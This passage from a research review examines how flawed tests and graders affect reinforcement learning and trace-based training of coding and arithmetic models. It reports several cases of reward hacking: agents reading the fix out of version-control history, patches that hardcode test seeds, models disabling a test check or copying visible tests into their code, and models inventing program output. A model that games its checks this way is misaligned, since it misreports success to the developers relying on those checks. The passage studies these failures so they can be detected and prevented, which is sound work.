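The gain probably has two causes. The audited set left out flawed tasks that had supplied about a fifth of the original set's gradient-carrying groups. Its never-solved tasks were also more useful, because a correct fix could earn the reward. They supplied 6.9% of the gradient-carrying groups, compared with 2.6% in the original set. The experiment can't separate the two effects. It mainly tests replacing flawed tasks with sound ones and provides little evidence about repair, because only 42 of the 512 audited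 tasks had a repaired issue.

The study covers one small model, one task collection and one training recipe, but other evidence supports its finding. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) used an AI judge to remove tasks with unclear issues or mismatched tests. Training on the remaining tasks improved scores on SWE-bench Pro and a multilingual version of SWE-bench, but not on SWE-bench Verified. In mathematics, automatic checkers often reject correct answers because of their format. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, includes an experiment by Xu and colleagues in which correcting such rejections raised the final score from 51.8 to 54.5.

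### Do stronger tests help?

The hardened set made no detectable difference. It scored 0.1 points below the audited set on SWE-bench Verified and 1.1 points above it on SWE-bench Pro. One run at 61.6% raised the Pro average, while the other two scored 55.6% and 54.9%.

The new tests were a weak treatment, catching only a quarter of the wrong patches in a sample from training. About half of these wrong patches were on tasks with no new tests. Zhang and colleagues had also discarded any test that rejected a patch that might be correct. For one task from pydantic, a Python library for checking data, they built five tests from counterexamples but could keep only one, which caught one of five wrong patches.

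*Arctic-SWE* reports a clear gain from stronger tests in the paired runs on 4,889 tasks described earlier. Its team started with 17,861 tasks from three public collections, all of which had passed the usual check with the reference fix. An AI agent then wrote plausible wrong patches and correct patches that differed from the reference fix, and ran them through the grader used in training. The agent judged the tests too loose on 30.0% of tasks and too strict on 17.6%.

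In one task from Pillow, an image library, a function crashes when inverting black-and-white images. The issue asks for it to stop crashing and flip every pixel. The test calls the function but doesn't check its output, so a patch that returned the image unchanged earned full reward.

Either of two differences could explain why one team found a gain and the other didn't. The agent had judged the original tests too loose on every task in the paired comparison, while only 143 of the 512 tasks in the hardened set got new tests. The *Arctic-SWE* runs were also much longer, with scores compared up to step 350.

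Each side of the comparison was a single run, so the 3.6-point lead for stronger tests could be due to chance. That is less likely because the lead is larger than the roughly 2-point difference between the team's repeated runs of one recipe in other experiments. The team also used the same SWE-bench Verified tasks to choose checkpoints and to report results.

Some of the strengthened tests may reject correct fixes. The team told the agent not to test details that the issue leaves open, but the final check was again only that the reference fix passes and the original code fails. The team later added a check that the new tests reject a specific shortcut that the old ones accepted, but ran it on only 20 tasks.

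*Arctic-SWE* also tests the effect of filtering. The team trained one model on 7,500 tasks that the agent had approved, 1,233 of them with a rewritten issue, and another on 7,500 tasks from the same collections. The model trained on approved tasks scored higher at all five points compared. But the agent had rejected more than 90% of the tasks in the second set and fewer than 60% of those in the whole pool, so the comparison probably overstates what a developer would gain by filtering an ordinary collection.

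### Why training reward cannot rank task sets

Developers can't compare task sets by how much reward the model earns on them in training, because that reward is calculated with the same tests that are being examined. In the runs by Zhang and colleagues, the filtered set had the highest average training reward, at 60.6%, followed by the audited set at 57.8% and the original at 52.1%. But the filtered set produced the smallest gain on new tasks.

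The hardened set shows the opposite problem. On the 143 tasks with new tests, its training reward was about 13 points below the audited set's, and nearly all of that gap came from stricter tests. Zhang and colleagues took patches from the audited runs, which had never used the new tests, and regraded them with those tests. The reward fell by 13 to 14 points. In the two seeds they compared, the model trained on the hardened set passed the new tests only 0.4 and 1.8 points more often than the model trained on the audited set.

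*Arctic-SWE* tracked the share of tasks that the model solved in all eight attempts. By step 250, this share was lower with strengthened tests than with the original ones (29% against 41%), but higher with approved tasks than with mostly rejected ones (35% against 24%). In both comparisons, training on the improved data gave better results on held-out tasks, so a rising success rate in training could mean either better tasks or looser tests.

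It can also mean cheating. In one *Arctic-SWE* run, the environments still contained later versions of the code, including the fix. The share of attempts that used the version-control tool to look at these versions rose from about 5% at step 10 to 99% by step 200. This exploit added 0.30 to the average reward.

Held-out benchmarks are a better guide, but they contain some of the same errors. Aggarwal and Hu flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified and 35% of the public SWE-bench Pro tasks as requiring unstated details. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of tasks in Pro are broken. Zhang and colleagues used a cleaned-up second version of Pro and assumed that the remaining errors affect all their training sets equally. But if a model has learned from flawed tasks to guess what maintainers would have done, strict benchmark tests might reward that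 habit and make the measured benefit of auditing too small.

### What an audit costs

Zhang and colleagues spent at least $1.30 per task on model use, not counting the runs in which GPT agents wrote and tested fixes. Even several times that amount would be small compared with the $200 or more that developers typically pay for a task.

It may be possible to check tasks for less money by having a model read the tests without running any code. Claude's judgments at that stage matched the final verdict on 91% of tasks, and GPT's matched on 95%. Nobody has yet trained a model on tasks selected by reading alone. A developer with a limited budget should start with the tasks that the model sometimes solves, because errors in those tasks affect training most and a pass-rate filter won't remove them.

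## Synthetic data from accepted traces: what passed the tests in SWE-smith and R2E-Gym

Bad tests can also affect a model trained only to imitate accepted traces, because a wrong patch that passes becomes an example to imitate. An audit of three public sets of such traces found wrong fixes in each set. It is less clear how much these fixes harm the models trained on them.

### From planted bugs to training data

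Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-smith*, built about 50,000 coding tasks by planting bugs in 128 working Python projects. For some bugs, a language model rewrote a function badly or undid an earlier improvement. For others, a program made a random change, such as deleting a condition. The team kept a change only if it broke a test that had previously passed. The reference fix is the reverse of the planted bug. A model then wrote an issue describing the fault. The total cost was $1,360, which included written issues for only about 10,000 of the tasks.

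The team then had stronger models, mainly Claude 3.7 Sonnet, make 17,906 attempts at 8,686 of the tasks. About 36% of the attempts passed, yielding 6,457 traces. Tasks that were solved repeatedly made the training data worse, so the team kept at most three traces per task, which left 5,016. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on these scored 40.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a gain of 33.4 points. *Skywork-SWE* (2025) describes the same process with more than 8,000 accepted traces.

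This method needs only one good trace per task and is easier to run than reinforcement learning. One founder told Barber and Denain that labs behind the leaders tend to prefer it because large reinforcement learning systems are hard to build. Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026) estimate in *SERA* that their supervised method matched the score of one reinforcement learning system at a twenty-sixth of the cost.

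A weak model may need supervised training before reinforcement learning. In *Data Recipes for Agentic Models*, the OpenThoughts-Agent paper, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to an eight-billion-parameter model, and its average score on three agent benchmarks rose only from 2.7% to 3.6%. When they started from a version already trained on accepted traces, the average rose from 15.1% to 21.7%.

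The main limit on training with accepted traces is the model that supplies them. Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward*, trained a shopping and payments assistant at PayPal on 157 simulated customer scenarios, with a language model judging success. Training the assistant on its own accepted traces raised its success rate on new scenarios from 65.6% to 67.1%. Training it on accepted traces from GPT-5, which succeeded 85.8% of the time, raised the rate to 77.3%. A lab that already has the strongest model has no such teacher, so it may have to rely on reinforcement learning to improve further.

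False positives also last longer in a dataset. In reinforcement learning, a wrong patch that passes the tests typically affects one update, and later attempts can outweigh it. A wrong patch in a dataset is repeated in every pass through the data, for everyone who downloads the data and trains on it. Repairing the test afterwards doesn't remove the trace. But because the dataset doesn't change, someone can go back and check what the tests accepted.

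### Running accepted patches beside the reference fix

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, did this for the 5,016 SWE-smith traces, as part of a wider study that also attacks benchmark tasks. The comparison has four steps:

1. Rajan extracts the submitted patch from each trace and sets aside any that match the reference fix.
2. Claude Opus 5.5 reads the issue, the reference fix and the accepted patch. It writes a script that calls the changed code on several inputs, and labels each input according to whether the issue describes it.
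3. The script runs in the task's own container, twice with the reference fix and once with the accepted patch. Rajan drops any input on which the two reference runs disagree.
4. If the accepted patch gives a different result on an input the issue describes, a model reviews the evidence and judges the patch wrong, harmless or unclear.

The labels matter because an issue rarely specifies every detail, so two correct patches may handle an unmentioned input differently. The reviewing model sees a patch only after running it has shown a difference, so it can clear suspect patches but can't flag new ones.

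Rajan compared 873 SWE-smith patches, one per task in 12 projects, with the reference fixes. Of these, 61% behaved differently from the reference fix on at least one input, and 19.4% (169 patches) did so on an input the issue describes. On review, 60 of the 169 were judged wrong, or 6.9% of all 873. Another 91 were judged harmless, often because they differed only in ordering or formatting, and 18 were unclear.

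A second model, which didn't see the first verdicts, agreed that 56 of the 60 fixes were wrong and judged 32 others wrong. The share of wrong fixes is therefore 6.4% if both reviews must agree and 10.5% if either is enough.

Rajan repeated the procedure on traces from *R2E-Gym* (2025), a collection whose reference fixes are real changes to Python projects. A third audit, of NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces dataset, sampled only traces that had passed their tests.

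| Dataset | Patches compared | Different on a described input | Judged wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith | 873 | 19.4% | 6.9% |
| R2E-Gym | 485 | 16.7% | 5.4% |
| Open-SWE-Traces | 384 | – | 2.3% |

These rates can't be used to rank the datasets. For Open-SWE-Traces, Rajan counted a patch as wrong only if two screening models and a stricter review all rejected it. If the patches rejected by only one screening model were all wrong too, the rate would be 4.4%.

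### What the wrong fixes look like

One SWE-smith patch checks for the random seeds the tests use and returns answers from a prepared table, so it passes without solving the problem for any other seed. Another changes the part of a login system that issues access tokens, but drops its checks for an encrypted connection and the signature method. In R2E-Gym, one patch sets a cookie for every subdomain of a website even when the developer has switched that option off.

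The first patch is an exploit. The other two could be ordinary mistakes, though they could still affect security. A model that imitates the first patch may learn to look for what the tests check, while imitating the other two is more likely to make it careless. The 6.9% figure includes both kinds of patch.

A second pass over the remaining SWE-smith traces brought the number of confirmed wrong fixes to 324, or 6.5% of the 5,016. For 290 of them, a model has written a new test that the reference fix passes and the wrong patch fails, and Rajan has confirmed both results by running it. All nine wrong fixes in Open-SWE-Traces also have such a test. These tests would reject the same patches when someone collects new traces. Model use for the audits' comparisons cost about $46 for the first SWE-smith sample and $27 for R2E-Gym.

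Claude models wrote the scripts and did every review, and no person labelled any of these cases, so the models may all miss the same problems. Even when a test is verified, the reference fix may not be the one that behaves correctly. In 15 of the harmless SWE-smith cases, the accepted patch followed the issue more closely than the reference fix did.

The rates are also well below the 26% that Zhang and colleagues found among passing patches in SWE-Gym. Part of the gap is probably because a nine-billion-parameter model wrote the SWE-Gym patches. But the two audits also looked for different faults. Zhang and colleagues counted patches that broke something that had worked before, even if the issue never mentioned it. Rajan did not review the 41% of SWE-smith patches that differed only on inputs outside the issue, where many such faults would be. The true share of wrong fixes in SWE-smith could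 therefore be considerably higher than 6.9%.

### What makes traces useful for training

If wrong fixes did a lot of damage, strict filtering should produce clearly better models. Most studies of trace selection haven't found this.

Raoof and colleagues tested one choice at a time. In each experiment they collected 10,000 traces, trained an eight-billion-parameter model on them, and measured its success on three agent benchmarks. The source of the tasks mattered most. Across 95 sources, scores on a 100-task sample of SWE-bench Verified ranged from 0% to 32%. SWE-smith ranked first overall, despite its wrong fixes. Mixing the top four sources gave more balanced scores across the benchmarks than SWE-smith alone.

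Rewriting the tasks to make them harder or more precise brought no reliable gain at 10,000 traces but helped at 100,000. Collecting more attempts at the same tasks stopped helping after about 31,600 traces, but scores kept rising when the team rewrote the 997 tasks from its smallest source into more than 21,000 variants.

Filters had a moderate effect. Choosing the tasks on which GPT-5 wrote the longest answers raised the average score by about three points over choosing tasks at random. The best trace filter removed traces with fewer than five turns. The strongest model produced the least useful traces for training. Models trained on traces from GPT-5.3-Codex averaged 11.9%, compared with 18.2% for those trained on traces from the older GLM-4.7. None of the trace filters compared checks whether the attempt passed its tests.

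Han (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Trajectory Data Curation for LoRA Fine-Tuning*, tested that filter as one of 16 ways of choosing traces to fine-tune a seven-billion-parameter model. The traces came from a pool of 67,074, of which 48% had solved their task. Han also scored each successful trace for quality, favouring those with few repeated errors, few steps, varied actions and good use of tool output.

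The number of traces mattered more than their quality. Doubling the data from 500 to 1,000 traces cut the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the text of unseen traces, by nearly 13%. Choosing the highest-quality traces instead of random ones cut the loss by less than 1% at 500 and 1,000 traces, and by 3.6% at 2,000. Keeping only successful traces was no better than choosing at random.

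The 3.6% gain is weaker evidence for quality filtering than it appears, because Han measured it on test traces selected with the same quality score. On a random set of test traces, the model trained on 2,000 high-quality traces had a loss of 0.394, the same as the model trained on 2,000 random ones. Training on high-quality traces seems to have made the model better at predicting similar traces.

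Loss is also a poor measure of the effect of wrong fixes, because a model can predict the text of a wrong patch as well as that of a right one. Han used loss because models of this size solve only about 1% of SWE-bench Verified, too few tasks to compare 16 training sets. None of the trained models produced properly formatted tool calls, so the study can't show which would be the best agent.

### Do failed attempts belong in the data?

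Some evidence favours keeping failed traces. Ahmad, Ludwig and colleagues (2026), in *Open-SWE-Traces*, trained one model on all 207,489 traces in the first version of their dataset and another on only those that solved the issue. In the mode without written reasoning, the model trained on all traces scored 59.8% on SWE-bench Verified, and the model trained on only the successful ones scored 57.7%. On a multilingual version of the benchmark, the scores were 57.1% and 49.6%, respectively.

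Dataset size could explain this result, because only 65,244 of the traces ended with the issue solved. The failed traces may also contain useful examples that the successful ones lack. *Terminal Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that work in a command line, warns that keeping only successes can remove examples of diagnosing and recovering from errors. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) includes instructions that allow an AI reviewer to count a trace as useful when the agent honestly stops at an obstacle it hasn't solved.

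Shen and colleagues went further and trained without tests. A teacher model changes some code in response to a vague request and describes the change. It then tries to reproduce the change using only that description, and the trace is scored by the share of the original lines it reproduces. With up to 7,400 traces, training only on those that met a strict threshold worked no better than training without a threshold. But the score measures agreement between two attempts by the same model. A trace with a low score may still contain a good patch, so the result doesn't show that wrong patches are harmless.

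More data isn't always better. In a controlled comparison in *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026), training on SWE-smith gave slightly worse results than training on the much smaller SWE-Gym, whose tasks come from real issues.

These findings conflict only partly with strict filtering, which can mean discarding every failed attempt or discarding attempts that cheat or pass with a wrong fix. Discarding every failed attempt would have removed more than two thirds of Ahmad and colleagues' data. But they did discard some attempts that cheated, even for the model they trained on both passing and failing attempts. They removed traces that altered the tests, and used a scanner to remove those that searched the code's history for the answer.

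None of these studies compares the same traces with and without the wrong fixes, and Rajan makes no claim about training. The studies' benchmarks would also miss some of the harm, because the tests in SWE-bench Verified accept some wrong patches.

### When a few cheating traces matter

The harm may appear only during later reinforcement learning. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Countdown-Code*, using an arithmetic game in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model can also edit the file that tests its answer, so it can pass without solving anything. Because the arithmetic is easy to check separately, the researchers could count every case of cheating.

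They collected about 16,000 traces from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed. About 1.2% of these were cheats, and most of those had succeeded unnoticed, so any filter based on test results would keep them. They trained several models on the traces, then ran GRPO with the test result as the main reward.

Only two of eight models learned to cheat when they went straight to reinforcement learning. Several of the others also learned to cheat when they had supervised training on the traces first. These models almost never cheated at the start of reinforcement learning, but they began to exploit the test within 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B ended up cheating on 96% of problems, while Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero, so the effect depends on the model.

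The main comparison is with models that had no supervised training, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the cheats from that of the other traces. Two other results suggest that the cheats had an effect. Qwen2.5-7B cheated by disabling the check in the test file, a method that appears in o4-mini's traces, while a model that learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone changed the target number. Khalifa and colleagues also trained three smaller models on sets of 2,000 traces with 5%, 10% or 20% cheats, and the models trained with 5% cheats were the slowest to start cheating.

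This is a toy task with an obvious loophole, and most wrong fixes in real collections may be less harmful than a disabled test. Still, a model trained on contaminated traces can appear unaffected until reinforcement learning begins, and the studies of trace selection mostly end before that stage.

By Han's figures, removing the wrong fixes would also raise the loss by only about 1%, since cutting 7% of the traces is about a tenth of a halving on a log scale. A developer who plans to continue with reinforcement learning should therefore remove confirmed exploits and wrong fixes first, but can reasonably keep honest attempts that failed.

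## Graders with planted errors: when training slows, stalls or collapses

In a real task collection, nobody knows exactly which rewards are wrong, so it is hard to measure how the wrong ones affect a model. Several teams have therefore planted the errors themselves. They start with a grader that they treat as correct, train a model on a damaged version or an imitation of it, and use the original grader only to measure the result. In these experiments, the kind of error often mattered more than its frequency.

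### An early experiment with an imitation grader

No program can check whether an answer to an open question is good, so developers often score answers with a reward model, a language model trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how far a developer can train a model towards higher scores from such a grader. Collecting enough human choices would have been expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of people and treated its "gold" scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of those pairs.

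They then optimised a language model against the proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and the answer with the highest proxy score is kept. In reinforcement learning, the proxy score is the reward. With both methods, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

One of their test questions was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The proxy scored "A sponge" highest among ten answers, but a sentence about debris in a tornado highest among 100. The top answer's proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while its gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. With 30,000 answers, the gold score was back up at 0.55. Because results on single questions are this erratic, the team averaged over many questions.

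To measure how far optimisation had moved the model from its starting point, they used the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and took its square root, d. With R as the gold score, set to 0 at the start, two formulas fitted the curves:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects how fast the gold score rises early on, and β how strongly further optimisation reduces that gain. Gao and colleagues chose the formulas because they fitted the data rather than deriving them from theory, but the best-of-n formula, chosen from data up to n = 1,000, correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

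For reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks where log d = α/β − 1. With invented values of α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.48 when d = 7.4, falls to 0.88 by d = 15, and is about zero at d = 20. If a slightly better grader lowers β by a tenth, to 0.18, the peak moves to d = 10.3 and is 26% higher.

Training the grader on more data raised gold scores and reduced over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxy was barely better than guessing. Going through the same 2,000 comparisons four times didn't help, but using 8,000 different ones did. No simple formula described the effect of data, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) also points out. A penalty for moving too far from the starting model had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early.

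Random noise in the proxy can't easily explain why the gold score falls. If the proxy were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for high proxy scores would partly select for lucky noise, so the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy but still rise. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for example, the proxy may go on rewarding length after it has stopped helping. They also warn that their models were too weak to manipulate a grader deliberately, so the curves may not hold for stronger models.

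### Random errors in pass/fail graders

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, asked whether random errors in a pass/fail grader only slow training down or also change where it ends. Their answer depends on one number:

J = true positive rate − false positive rate

The true positive rate is the share of correct solutions that the grader accepts. J is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses at random.

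J is also the average difference in reward between a correct solution and a wrong one. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, so the average gap in advantage is J/σ. As long as J is positive, updates shift probability from wrong solutions to correct ones. In the team's mathematical model, a lower J slows this shift but doesn't change the end point, so a grader with a J of 0.5 needs roughly twice as many steps as a perfect one.

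They tested this by training a three-billion-parameter model on 10,239 Python problems while flipping the grader's verdicts at random. Each result is an average of five runs.

| J | Wrong solutions accepted | Correct solutions rejected | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
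| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The untrained model solved about 12.8%, so training helped when J was positive, did almost nothing at zero and destroyed the model's ability just below zero. The experiment doesn't confirm that all graders with a positive J lead to the same end point, because the runs stopped after two passes through the data, when the models trained with noisy graders were still behind.

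False positives also did more damage than false negatives at the same J, and the formula partly explains why. A grader that rejects most correct solutions passes very few attempts on hard problems, so σ is small and each pass counts for more. At a success rate of 13%, J/σ is about 1.6 for the grader with only false negatives and 0.7 for the one with only false positives, although the difference is smaller in groups of eight attempts.

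Most usable test suites probably exceed the threshold easily, and *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) places weak tests used in practice well above it.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, looked at how much random error an eight-billion-parameter model can tolerate. They used 374 training problems from MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises with three tests each. With probability p, they inverted every test result for a whole group of 16 attempts. Inverting the results reverses the sign of every advantage A, so the average signal is

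(1 − p)A − pA = (1 − 2p)A

At 20% noise, 60% of the signal is left, and on average it still points the right way.

| Share of groups inverted | Average signal left | Best score on 90 held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0.900 |
| 10% | 80% | 0.894 |
| 20% | 60% | 0.896 |
| 30% | 40% | 0.880 |
| 40% | 20% | 0.817 |
| 50% | 0% | 0.599 |

At two fixed times late in training, the average score was within one point of clean training for noise up to 20%, and about two points below it at 30%. These results don't establish a safe limit, since the 95% confidence interval at 20% noise runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better than clean training. Plesner and colleagues also say that their results don't establish a general threshold.

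Inverting whole groups may also be an unusually mild error. At 10% noise, the final score was 0.883 with whole groups inverted, 0.863 with single attempts inverted and 0.852 with single test results inverted, though the last two scores come from only two runs each. Errors in single attempts can change which attempts in a group look best. At this noise level, about four groups in five contain at least one such error.

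If a developer knows the grader's error rates, the training method can correct for them. Cai and colleagues built such corrections into GRPO and rechecked some rejected answers during training to estimate the false negative rate. Their corrections assume that errors are random and occur at fixed rates.

### Why repeatable errors are different

Random errors average out because no behaviour reliably triggers them. But if the grader makes the same mistake whenever an answer has some feature, the model can learn to produce that feature.

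Suppose a model works honestly in 90 of 100 attempts and gets half of them right. In the other ten, it invents the output of a program it never ran and is always wrong. If a grader accepts a random 20% of wrong answers, honest attempts receive an average reward of 0.6 and invented outputs receive 0.2, so training favours honest work.

Now suppose the grader's only mistake is to accept any answer that contains a program's output. It accepts ten of the 55 wrong answers, or 18%, so by that measure it is slightly better than the random grader. But attempts with invented outputs now earn 1, while honest attempts earn 0.5 on average, so training makes inventing more common. When half of all attempts have invented outputs, the grader accepts 67% of wrong answers. If all attempts eventually have them, every answer is wrong and the grader accepts them all.

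In this example, the exploit earns more reward on average than honest work if the grader accepts it more often than honest attempts succeed. If the model solves a task honestly only 2% of the time, an exploit that works 5% of the time would earn more.

### Delay, plateau and collapse

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues planted repeatable errors in graders. Their tasks were sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can check exactly. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B with a variant of GRPO, then measured true accuracy on 500 new sums.

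| Planted error | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random half of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
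| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors only delayed training, except that OLMo hadn't caught up by the end when the grader rejected half of its correct answers. A grader that rejected a common format also only caused a delay, because the models stopped using the format and then learned normally. OLMo improved even when the grader rejected everything in English, because the model got past the grader by adding repetitive English words that confused the language detector.

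Repeatable false positives were much worse. When the grader passed near misses, both models improved for about 50 steps, until almost every attempt was close enough to pass. Most groups then carried no training signal, so accuracy plateaued.

Models rewarded for the trigger word "Certainly" put it at the start of their answers and went on calculating, mostly correctly, but those rewarded for "python" started writing code and making up its output. For the sum above, one of them gave −33.054 instead of 79.637. Their accuracy collapsed to almost zero because they had replaced the calculation with made-up code output.

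An AI judge can cause a similar decline without any planted error. Plesner and colleagues replaced the tests with a model that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the best score was 0.871, close to the result of clean training. With a four-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the scores the judge gave kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct work, so checking only for false negatives would not have distinguished them. Each judge was used in only one run, so the exact gap is uncertain.

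### What decides the outcome

A grader's error rate before training predicted the damage poorly. In one test, Egashira and colleagues used a grader that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer. It accepted fewer wrong answers at the start than a grader that accepted near misses on both sides, but it produced a worse model, probably because it pushed the model towards answers that were consistently too high or too low.

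To find a better predictor, they trained OLMo about 60 times, each time with a grader that accepted any answer containing a particular three-word phrase. For each phrase, they calculated a "conditional advantage", which is the average advantage, measured with the correct grader, of the untrained model's attempts that contain the phrase. It is positive if those attempts tend to be better than the others.

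| Phrase that always passes | Share of attempts before training | Conditional advantage | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

Phrases correlated with good work made training plateau. A common phrase correlated with bad work made it collapse, and with "reason step by", the model repeated its instructions over and over. A rarer phrase correlated with bad work was mostly harmless, because the reward for correct answers eliminated it before it could spread.

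A developer could do a rough version of this with recorded traces. For each suspected flaw, they would count how many traces trigger it and have an expert check whether those traces are better or worse than the rest. Flaws that bad attempts trigger often are the most urgent to fix.

An exploit's rarity is weak reassurance, though, because every phrase in this experiment appeared in at least 5% of attempts. The results therefore provide little evidence about very rare exploits, such as the cheating that spread quickly in some of Khalifa and colleagues' models.

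A flaw that ruins one model can also be harmless to another. A small Qwen model that had already been trained to follow instructions never wrote "python" in this task, so a grader that rewarded the word did not harm it. A developer who switches to a different starting model would need to look for exploits again.

Two further tests suggest that partly fixing a grader can still help. When the grader accepted "python" answers only 80% of the time, training was slow but didn't collapse completely. At 50%, the models stopped exploiting the flaw and learned almost normally. This fits the earlier example, in which an exploit spreads only if it earns more reward than honest work.

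The team also used the correct grader at regular intervals. Using it in one step out of ten mostly fixed the plateaus. For "python", this only slowed the collapse, but using it every second step prevented it. In most cases the models kept the trigger and learned to include it in correct answers, so they would probably go back to exploiting the flaw if the correct grader were withdrawn.

These results come from artificial arithmetic problems, with one simple flaw planted in the grader at a time. The pattern held across three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter model, but a real grader for agents may have many flaws that interact.

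### When the prompt contains the tests

Even an obvious loophole can survive an ordinary holdout. *The Weakest Link* (Zimmer, Ji and colleagues, 2026) trained a coding model with half a billion parameters on about 4,000 problems. The reward was 1 if the code passed all the tests. The prompt included those tests, as is usual for MBPP.

With GRPO, the model learned to copy the tests from the prompt into its code. It scored 92.0% on 500 held-out MBPP problems, but 1.8% when an AI judge also had to find no error in the solution. The exploit worked on these new problems because they too had visible tests and the same kind of grader.

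The team's own method penalised the small model whenever its output became too unlikely according to a larger teacher model. The model trained this way passed the tests on only 45.6% of problems but scored 34.2% on the stricter measure. A developer choosing between the two models by test score would have picked the one that had learned almost nothing useful.

The exact value of 1.8% depends on the AI judge. A person checked 60 of the judge's verdicts and agreed with all of them, but those were on mathematics problems. Still, errors by the judge are unlikely to explain a 90-point gap. The obvious fix is to hide the tests, as SWE-Gym does, although an agent with access to files may still find them.

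### Gains from random rewards

After training, developers usually compare the model with the version they started from. Models can improve even when trained on rewards that carry no information about correctness, so an improvement does not prove that the grader works.

According to *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), *Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025) first showed that models such as Qwen2.5-Math became substantially more accurate when the rewards were random or wrong. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reused a random reward scheme from *Spurious Rewards* in which every answer has a 50% chance of earning 1, whatever it contains.

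Researchers disagree about the reason for the gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* links them to memorised answers, which training makes the model more likely to recall. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) gives more weight to clipping, a standard limit on how far one update can change the model. With clipping, random rewards mainly change how varied the model's outputs are. The paper's team believes its training data did not overlap with Qwen2.5-Math's, so memorised training problems may not be the whole explanation. Researchers also disagree about how widely the result applies. According to Plesner and colleagues, Zhu and Kang replied that wrong rewards do make models worse.

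The experiments with planted errors produced similar gains, but with simpler explanations. At 50% noise, the test results in Plesner and colleagues' study carried no information on average, yet the best score was 0.599, compared with 0.487 for the untrained model. The grader still took points off for answers without a properly marked block of code, and the untrained model often ran out of space before finishing one, so at least part of the gain could come from better formatting.

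In the study of sums, training with the flawed grader that accepted "Certainly" still raised Qwen's accuracy from 20.6% to 64.3%. Much of that gain was available without training, since making the untrained model's choice of tokens less random raised its accuracy to 53.3%.

A more informative comparison is a short control run with the same tasks and settings but random rewards. If training with the real grader doesn't clearly beat this control, the gain isn't evidence that the model learned from the grader's verdicts. Even a grader that does far better than random can have a flaw that holds the model back. The model trained with the four-billion-parameter judge gained 22 points over its starting score, compared with 41 for clean training.

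## MBPP: training on weak tests and on strong tests

In most of the experiments above, researchers deliberately put flaws in the graders. The gaps in an ordinary test suite may be harder to exploit, because nobody designed a trigger for them. In the 2026 study *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Chuyifei Zhang trained some small coding models on MBPP's original tests and others on a much larger set of tests for the same exercises. The original tests kept rewarding wrong programs throughout training, yet the models trained on them ended up about as capable as the others.

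Rajan's audits had not covered training, and Rajan had named a direct comparison at equal computing cost as the natural next step.

### Two sets of runs that differ only in their tests

MBPP has about three tests per exercise, and MBPP+, from the later EvalPlus project, adds about 105 generated tests for each. Chuyifei Zhang trained one set of models with the original tests as the grader and another with the extra tests. Both sets started from Qwen2.5-Coder with 1.5 billion parameters and used the same 250 exercises, the same five random seeds and 400 steps of GRPO with groups of eight. Zhang then repeated the procedure with two other small models, from the DeepSeek-Coder and Llama families.

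The held-out tasks were 128 other MBPP exercises and 164 problems from HumanEval+, a similar collection. The held-out score always came from the extra tests, whichever tests a model had trained on.

The extra tests replaced the originals, and for 313 of MBPP's 378 exercises the two sets have no test in common. A program can therefore pass the strong tests and fail a weak one. This happened in 1.25% of the rewarded attempts in the main strong-test runs.

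Chuyifei Zhang preregistered the main questions, committing to the hypotheses and analysis in writing before the data existed. The plan set 1.5 percentage points as the largest acceptable loss in held-out score. Other findings are exploratory, meaning they come from analyses done after seeing the data, so chance could more easily explain them.

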